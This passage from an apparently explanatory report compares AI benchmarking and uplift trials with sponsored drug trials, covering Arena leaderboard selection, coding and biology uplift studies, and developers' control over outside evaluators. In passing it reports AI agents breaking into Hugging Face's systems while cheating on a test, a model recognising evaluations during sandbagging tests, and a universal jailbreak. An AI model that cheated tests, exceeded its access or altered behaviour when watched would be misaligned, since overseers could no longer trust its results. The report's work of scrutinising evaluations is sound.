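METR published all three estimates in a post that OpenAI had to approve, and said that none was a robust measure of what the system could do. The standard method works like a primary outcome fixed in advance. Without a standard method, a developer could have reported any one of the three figures and described it accurately.

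When a task has no single correct answer, someone has to judge the responses, and the judge may have ties to one of the developers. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that some companies sell training data to AI developers and run leaderboards that rank those developers' models. They simulated two such companies, using the AI models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human experts. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' answers to 805 new questions.

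In Bansal and Maini's simulation, GPT-4o favoured the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, and Claude favoured its own copy 61% of the time. On a scale like the one popular leaderboards use, GPT-4o's copy was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude judged. The simulation shows that a judge can bias a ranking without seeing which model wrote an answer. It doesn't show that any company's ranking is biased, and Bansal and Maini said they saw no such effect in the rankings of Scale AI, their main example.

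### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has a stronger defence against biased judges. Visitors to its website type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

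On Arena's scale, a model with a lead of 50 points should win about 57% of its contests with the lower-ranked one, ignoring ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that this blinding was not enough, because some developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. From January to March 2025 they collected about 5,900 contests and asked each unnamed model who had made it. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Including a separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. Some of these attributions may be wrong, since models can misreport who made them. Meta was also about to release Llama 4, and a different three months might have put another company first. The abstract of the paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 private versions then made one model public,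 which ranked second.

Picking the best of several scores raises the expected result even if every version is equally good. If the scores of *N* versions are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the highest score will on average be

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\mu+s\,e_N,\qquad e_N=N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

with φ and Φ as in the earlier formula for selective publication.

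| Versions tested (*N*) | Expected lead of the best over the average (*e*_N, in standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. Going from 1 to 10 adds more than twice as much as going from 10 to 50.

Singh and colleagues simulated Arena scores and found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives an increase of about 100 points for 10 versions, a figure apparently left over from an earlier simulation. The two results imply that scores vary across versions with a standard deviation of about 27 and 65 points, respectively.

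They also ran a small test on Arena itself, entering the same model twice under different names without telling the operators. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

### Luck and real improvement

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a developer that can discard the lower of two scores benefits from noise. The more important disagreement was over the size of the effect, which Arena calculated as a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen, and that this choice determined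 the answer. Arena also argued that the simulation combined the effect of luck with the effect of choosing a version that really is better, which a leaderboard is supposed to help developers do.

Some algebra separates the two. Let τ be the standard deviation of the versions' true scores, and σ the standard deviation of the noise that comes from having a limited number of votes. Then *s*² = τ² + σ², and the expected gain splits into

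$$e_N\,s=\underbrace{e_N\frac{\tau^2}{s}}_{\text{better version}}+\underbrace{e_N\frac{\sigma^2}{s}}_{\text{luck}}$$

The intervals around the two identical entries imply that σ was about 11 points. If *s* was 27, as in the simulation with 20 versions, about 42 of the 50 points would come from choosing a better version and about 8 from luck. With 20 identical versions, the gain would be only about 20 points, all from luck. More votes would reduce the noise further, which helps to explain Arena's low estimate.

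The effect of luck also shrinks after a model's release if voting continues. If 3,000 early votes overstate a score by 11 points, another 3,000 votes will cut the error to about 5.5 points. Arena is therefore right that luck alone can't keep a weak model near the top for long.

A version of a model can be better on Arena without being better elsewhere, because the score measures which answers Arena's visitors prefer. Extra votes won't correct for that. Meta customised the version of Llama 4 Maverick it tested on Arena for human preference, and released a different version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clear. The tested model's name included the word "Experimental", but readers could learn little from that about what Meta had changed.

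In its first response to the paper, Arena stressed that it published scores only for models that developers released. Willison objected that this rule still let a company test dozens of versions and keep the low scores secret. Readers can't tell how many results the company chose from, just as they can't when some of a drug's trials go unpublished.

### Questions, rivals and interests

Testing more versions also gives a developer more of the questions that Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 29.7% between them. Arena objected that the true share of open models was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted 41 fully open-source models separately, and including them brings the total to 38.6%, which is closer to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it showed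 the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that it had explained this in its policy.

A developer could train on these questions, and some are repeated: 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, in which an AI judges answers to 500 Arena questions. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Singh and colleagues describe the increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is 26 percentage points, as a gain of 112%. On MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data did not make the model better overall.

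Arena replied that a test judged by an AI instead of human voters can't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but that correlation may weaken once developers train on Arena's questions. The experiment shows that such training could help a developer, but not that any company did it.

The comparison also depends on which rivals remain on the site. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the questions people asked before it was retired. In the researchers' simulation with four models, the final ranking changed when one was retired while the mix of questions was shifting.

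Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than rivals' models. They disclosed this. Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. According to the paper, Cohere first tested models privately for the study, to measure the advantage of doing so. Arena has interests too, since it was defending its own product and needs developers to supply models.

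### What Arena changed

Arena denied having a secret policy and pointed out that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. An undated later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, includes the statement. Private testing was common by then or soon after. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside just over 400 public models.

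In September 2025 LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, said it would mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it had collected enough fresh votes after release. It also began publicly listing retired models. To guard against a repeat of the Maverick case, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a score published shortly before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena will remove the model if they differ. Once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

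These changes deal with luck and mismatched versions but do not reveal how many versions a developer tried. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every private score and limiting each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently newer policy, has no equivalent of trial registration. It still allows a developer to test several versions, states no maximum, sends the results to the developer privately and lets it withdraw a model during testing.

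### An outside analysis of a company's data

OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool answers doctors' clinical questions, let outside researchers make some of these choices when it took part in a comparison with three general-purpose systems. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), none of whom is affiliated with the company, report the results and each party's role in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied most of the questions, and recruited and paid the doctors who rated the answers. Three of the outside researchers fixed the analysis in advance, and Jean Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which.

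The raters, 149 American doctors, compared pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. Each system's score was its share of wins minus its share of losses. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8), Claude Opus 4.8 scored −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, completeness, the quality of its sources and how easily a doctor could check the answer.

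The blinded analysis prevented anyone from choosing a statistical method because it favoured OpenEvidence, but it could not correct for the choice of questions, which came from doctors already using OpenEvidence's product. On 187 questions from HealthBench, an existing benchmark, the company's score for accuracy fell to 14.1 points (3.3 to 25.3), although the difference between the two sets could be due to chance. OpenEvidence had also tuned its tool for this kind of user, whereas the researchers gave the general systems little special instruction. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what a doctor would get by typing a question into each system, but not of how well the rivals could do with similar tuning.

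The choice of raters is another weakness. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the respondents had an account with the company, and account holders favoured its answers more strongly than the others (33.8 points against 22.6 on accuracy). But doctors without an account also put OpenEvidence first, so familiarity can't explain the whole result. Feng and colleagues disclosed all of this and published the questions, answers and ratings, so sceptics can redo the analysis.

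None of the studies described above compares developers' own scores with independent scores for the same systems across many benchmarks, so they can't be used to estimate a sponsorship effect for AI, as Oostrom did for psychiatric drugs.

Feng and colleagues discuss a study in *Nature Medicine* that reached the opposite conclusion. General-purpose systems beat specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several measures. Its questions came from a version of ChatGPT that an institution provided for its staff, and 12 doctors from one institution scored each answer separately. In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that won. Doctors may ask the two kinds of tool different things, so both results could be correct for the questions each study used. A study that mixed questions from both sources, and had the same doctors rate all the answers, would show how much of the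 disagreement comes from the questions.

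## Randomised trials of AI assistance, and the direction of the developer's interest

Benchmarks and leaderboards compare AI systems with one another, while other studies measure what a system does for the people who use it. These studies are the closest match to drug trials because they randomly assign participants to work with or without access to the AI. Researchers often call such an experiment an uplift study if it measures how much access to AI improves people's performance on a task.

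Which result benefits the developer depends on the task. A company that sells a coding assistant gains if programmers in a trial work much faster with it. If a trial tests whether a company's chatbot could help an amateur make a virus, the company may gain if the trial finds no effect.

### When participants know who has the AI

A placebo capsule can look exactly like a drug, but nobody would mistake a blank screen for a working chatbot. Participants in these trials therefore almost always know which group they are in, and that can change how hard they try. Let *k*₁ be the change in performance that comes from knowing that one has the AI, and *k*₀ the change that comes from knowing that one doesn't. Then

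$$\text{measured difference}=\text{effect of the AI}+k_1-k_0$$

Suppose the AI raises test scores by 5 points. If people in the control group feel cheated and score 3 points lower than they otherwise would, the trial will show a difference of 8 points. If they instead work harder to prove they don't need the AI, and score 3 points higher, the trial will show a difference of 2 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, warns of both reactions. It also warns that people with a new tool may do better for a while because they are excited about it.

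The control group's reaction is the more serious problem. People who use AI at work know they are using it, so some extra confidence may be part of its ordinary effect. But outside a trial, people are rarely assigned at random to work without it.

Investigators can still blind the people who score the work, or use an automatic test that needs no judgement. Neither measure affects how hard the participants try.

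### Faster and slower programmers

An early trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, found a very large benefit. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and randomly gave 45 access to Copilot. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Everyone had to write a simple web server and was timed until it passed twelve automatic tests. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

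Several features of the trial suited the product. The task was short and self-contained, and participants could see the tests in advance. Pay rewarded speed, ranging from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The researchers did not measure the quality of the code beyond whether it passed the tests. The job advert named Copilot and described it as a productivity tool, so the control group knew which tool they had not been given. The researchers had an ordinary reason for setting everyone the same task, since it made the times easy to compare.

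The average times also leave out people who never finished, and finishing was not random. Leaving them out probably didn't exaggerate the benefit, though. Apparently 35 people finished in each group, but the control group started with slightly more, so it lost more people, and they would probably have been among its slowest.

Three years later, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite, with tasks taking 19% longer when programmers were allowed to use AI. The researchers worked at METR, the organisation that measures AI systems' time horizons, and the paper's acknowledgements name no funder. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers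 randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. They also reported their own working times, so any bias from their expectations should have made AI look faster. Peng's participants instead underestimated the gain from Copilot, guessing that it had raised their productivity by 35%. In a post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) said that people's inability to estimate the speedup was a more reliable lesson than the slowdown itself.

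The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers reported the smaller figure that adjusted for this. They thought AI had performed poorly partly because the projects were large and the programmers already knew them well. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

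### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to make programmers faster, but called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

| | Peng and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | METR's follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 95 freelancers | 16 experienced open-source programmers | 57 open-source programmers |
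| Tasks | One small web server | 246 real tasks in familiar projects | More than 800 real tasks |
| What chance assigned | People | Tasks | Tasks |
| Outcome | Time to pass twelve tests | Self-reported time, including changes after review | Self-reported time |
| Pay | $20 to $160, more for speed | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Change in time with AI (95% interval) | −56% (−89% to −21%) | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%). New: −4% (−15% to +9%) |
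| Who ran it | Staff of GitHub, Microsoft and MIT | METR | METR |

The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

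Suppose AI cuts the time by 10% on half of a programmer's tasks and by 50% on the other half, and all the tasks take equally long without it. The true average saving is 30%. If the programmer keeps half of the second group out of the trial, the measured saving falls to (10 + 0.5 × 50)/1.5, or about 23%. Randomisation still divides the remaining tasks fairly, but they no longer represent the programmer's work. A run-in period, which removes patients before randomisation, can distort a drug trial in the same way.

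Other problems arose after the tasks were randomly assigned. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that recent models speed programmers up, but adds that this kind of trial is "now unreliable". METR's judgement relies partly on interviews, and its first trial gives reason to be wary of interviews.

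### Why funding cannot explain the whole contrast

Sponsorship may not explain why the company's trial found a large benefit and the independent one found harm, because the trials also tested different tools on different people doing different work. In 2022, freelancers used Copilot to write a small program from scratch. In 2025, the programmers mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models, and their changes had to satisfy the reviewers of projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

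Results also differed by 37 percentage points between two trials that METR itself ran, from a 19% slowdown in the first to an 18% speedup among returning programmers in the second. The two intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of the change. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, warns that GitHub-funded research on Copilot may be biased toward its sponsor, but attributes the conflicting results in this field mainly to the type of task, the age of the code and the programmer's experience.

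Oostrom could isolate the effect of sponsorship because different funders had tested the same pairs of drugs. To do the same here, researchers would need the maker of a coding assistant and an outsider to test the same version on the same tasks with similar programmers. None of the trials described above comes close. Funding may still have affected the results through the choice of task. Becker and colleagues say that Peng's web server task was unlike most programming and probably resembled examples in the AI's training data, which would have given Copilot an advantage.

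A developer can also bias a study through its choice of outcome. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes an internal Anthropic study which reported that the company's engineers felt much more productive and that each completed more code changes a day. The number of changes can rise without any more work being done if people split the same work into smaller pieces. The review also reports data from 22,000 programmers in which individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per programmer grew several times faster.

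### How a safety study can find nothing

Safety researchers use uplift studies to test whether AI could help people do something dangerous. If a study detects no effect, the developer can more easily argue for releasing its system with few restrictions. Several ordinary design choices make that result more likely, even if the AI does help.

The simplest way to hide an effect of AI is to use a small sample, which can also hide a drug's side effects. A strict correction for multiple tests makes the problem worse. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect on one outcome at the usual 5% level, testing ten outcomes and dividing the threshold by ten lowers that chance to about 50%. The correction makes it harder for a company to advertise a lucky result from a productivity trial, but in a safety study it makes real dangers easier to miss as well as reducing false alarms.

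A short study may end before people have learned to use the AI well or reached the stage at which it would help them. Weak elicitation can also hide an effect. Elicitation means getting an AI model to show its full ability, for example by training the participants or switching off the model's refusals. Testing without it is like testing a drug at too low a dose. The developer can also set a high threshold for concern. If only a doubling of people's success rate counts as dangerous, a study that finds a 50% increase can truthfully conclude that the AI did not cross the threshold.

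These choices often have good reasons. Short studies with few people cost less, ordinary users don't receive expert training, and a regulator may not want to act on a trivial effect. But a reader who sees only "no significant uplift" can't tell whether the AI was harmless or the study was too weak to detect the harm.

In OpenAI's 2024 study, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered questions about creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, average scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. OpenAI called this a mild uplift at most and reported that it was not statistically significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction for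 multiple comparisons was too strict for a safety study, and that a simpler analysis would have found a significant effect.

Both sides were partly right. An uncorrected test chosen afterwards is weak evidence, but the study was also too small to be reassuring. Even without a correction, with about 25 people in each of its four groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference among biologists or among students only if that difference was at least 0.8 standard deviations. It also tested written answers, which can't show whether the participants could do the laboratory work.

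### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a much more demanding study. It put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

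Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.052\times0.948}{77}+\frac{0.066\times0.934}{76}}\approx0.038$$

or 3.8 points. The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. (A method better suited to such small counts gives −10 to +7.) An increase of 6 points on the internet group's 6.6% would nearly double the success rate, so the trial did not show that AI has no effect.

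The trial did provide evidence against the very large effect its planners had expected, which was a success rate of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group, a difference of nearly 22 percentage points. But Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 68.8% of people managed to grow the cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks combined, devised after the trial, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People who progress further may be more likely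 to succeed if they have more time, but the trial could not test that.

Few of the design choices explain the null result. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before randomisation, and provided models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They used a one-sided test, which makes an increase easier to detect, and did not correct the secondary outcomes for multiple testing. The people who assessed samples and analysed data did not know who had used AI. Participants may still have made poor use of the AI, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to examine. However, people who used the AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

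Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so there is no sign that the control group gave up.

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the three companies that made the AI models, and Sentinel Bio is a biosecurity funder. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which was consulted on the design and authorised publication. Staff of several AI companies also helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began and the analysis plan later, but before the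 people analysing the data knew which group each participant was in. A funder that wanted a reassuring result would also have had little reason to accept one-sided tests and models with their safeguards removed.

It isn't obvious which result an AI company would want. Evidence that a model helps amateurs in a laboratory could delay its release, but it could also make the model look powerful to investors, or make the company look conscientious for having tested it. A company might even welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. AI companies have themselves publicised biological misuse as one of the most important emerging risks. Readers can usually tell which result a drug trial's sponsor hopes for, but with a safety study they may need to know whether the company is about to release a product, raise money or argue for regulation.

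### What the 2026 guidelines ask for

The proposed standard that warns about control groups' reactions contains 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI. Under these guidelines, researchers should register one primary outcome and their analysis in advance, record the exact AI system they used and check whether people in the control group secretly used AI. They should also give the control group a similar interface with the AI switched off. Participants will usually still know which group they are in, so researchers should report separately whether the participants, researchers, assessors and analysts were blinded.

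The guidelines also require researchers to disclose who funded the study and who had authority over its design, analysis and publication. Researchers must specifically mention any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free access to its AI. Reports should give the size of an effect with its confidence interval and state which people, tasks and AI system the finding covers.

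Under one of the stricter rules, a novel claim about the effects of AI should have a *P* value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. This would prevent many false positives, but it does not detect bias. The company's result in Peng's trial would pass, with a *P* value of 0.0017, while the slowdown in METR's independent 2025 study would fail, with a *P* value of about 0.03 by a rough calculation from METR's interval. In a safety study, the stricter threshold would also make it easier to report no effect, unless the researchers recruited about 70% more people to keep the same chance of detecting one. Under the guidelines, however, researchers should plan their sample size for the stricter threshold and treat *P* values as a matter of degree.

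The guidelines suggest an equivalence test for studies meant to show little or no effect. As in a noninferiority trial, the researchers set a margin in advance and must show that any effect is probably smaller than the margin. If Hong and colleagues had set a margin of 5 percentage points, their result would have failed the test, because the interval extends to +6. With a true success rate of 6.6% in both groups, they would have needed about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing, roughly five times as many as they had.

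*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper, describes its proposals as a starting point rather than a finished standard. Nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better trials.

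## Who may test an AI system, who approves the report, and which safeguards carry over

Anyone can test a released AI system by paying to use it. Before release, only the developer has the system, so the developer decides who may test it, for how long and with what information. A drug company has similar power over researchers who want to study a drug it has not yet put on sale.

### What outside testers need

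Even testers who don't depend on a developer for money need it to give them time with the version that customers will get. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version.

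Investigators of an incident need time too. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

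To measure what a model can do, testers also need a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. METR received what it called a "railfree" version for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer prepares this version, and any remaining refusals will make the model look less capable and therefore safer.

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can show whether the answer is trustworthy. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 information suggesting that high scores might stop its release or cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered nearly every question correctly, so it did not seem to be underperforming on purpose.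 Only the traces gave Apollo a reason to be cautious about this result. In 52% of these samples, they contained moderate or stronger signs that the model had identified the situation as a test, compared with none in the control condition.

Testers may also need facts that only the developer knows. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Because its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was unreliable, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had told it about incidents of misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked. That inference is reasonable, but METR could not know how many incidents OpenAI had missed or withheld.

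Developers can also influence the harness. OpenAI's playbook describes an AISI cybersecurity test in which performance improved by up to 59% when the testers let the model process ten times as much text, and was still improving at the highest limit. OpenAI therefore advises testers on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding harness. Better performance in a safety test works against OpenAI's interest, because it makes the model look more dangerous. But the playbook also suggests Codex as a common harness for comparing coding systems, and OpenAI's models may be better suited to it than rival models are.

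### METR's agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR explains that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and received sensitive information. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential material and not judge METR's safety conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

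METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The version without safeguards, the raw reasoning traces and the internal incidents were non-public, so OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on much of what made the evaluation more informative than an ordinary test of a released model. METR warns readers not to treat the report as "robust formal oversight".

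The cuts to the GPT-5 report seem to have been modest. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that they removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning traces, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He said none of them affected the conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but if METR had wanted to please OpenAI, it would have had little reason to draw attention to the cuts.

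OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Under one clause, a tester needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything from the work. The clause does not state the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse, and it treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A less restrictive extract lets researchers publish noncommercial work on a generally available version without approval and ends the duty of confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets.

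OpenAI says it reviews reports for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which goes further than METR's informal understanding. A developer can spot real mistakes, but a disagreement about whether a model "can" do something dangerous may involve both the facts and the conclusion.

The trial protocols that Kasenda and colleagues examined show that many drug companies have had rights similar to OpenAI's. A requirement for written approval is among the strongest of these terms and gives a company much more power than a short delay for patents. However, METR told its readers about OpenAI's rights, whereas articles on drug trials seldom mention such terms.

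A developer can also influence a report without using its legal rights, because evaluators want it to cooperate again. METR is unusually open about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of several companies. METR writes that its need for good working relationships affected the exercise's design and some smaller decisions. It offered companies a "silent exit", which let them leave without readers knowing. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and in some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. Because of such exits, the published assessments may be a favourable selection, as published drug trials often are.

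METR does publish criticism. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, among other things. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic gave METR the full text, and METR told readers whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for each kind of redaction. An evaluator in this position can warn readers about a misleading redaction without revealing what the developer removed.

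### Who pays and who owns the test

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, although some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. That prevents the most direct pressure, but an assessor that wants another contract still has a reason to avoid offending the client, as a medical writing agency does.

An evaluator's other business with the developer can matter more than the fee. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers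 they assess.

Nonprofit evaluators can avoid this problem if they raise their own money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. But few organisations could raise that much, and donors can have their own views about AI and its risks.

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The following month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier systems. Epoch did not disclose until about that time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that it was involved.

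Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

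Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a developer could gain from seeing them without training on them, for instance by learning which kinds of mathematics to focus on. Keeping a test secret from the public therefore does not help much if the developer with the most to gain has already seen it. Because OpenAI's role was disclosed late, the first people to read about the benchmark also could not take that role into account. Bansal and Maini pointed out that some other test owners sell training data to the developers they rank.

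### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wanted such assessors to follow, which included giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is sensible if a report describes a security weakness that criminals could use, but if the delay has no fixed limit, a company could also use it to postpone bad news until after a launch.

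In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and only METR has reached the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval.

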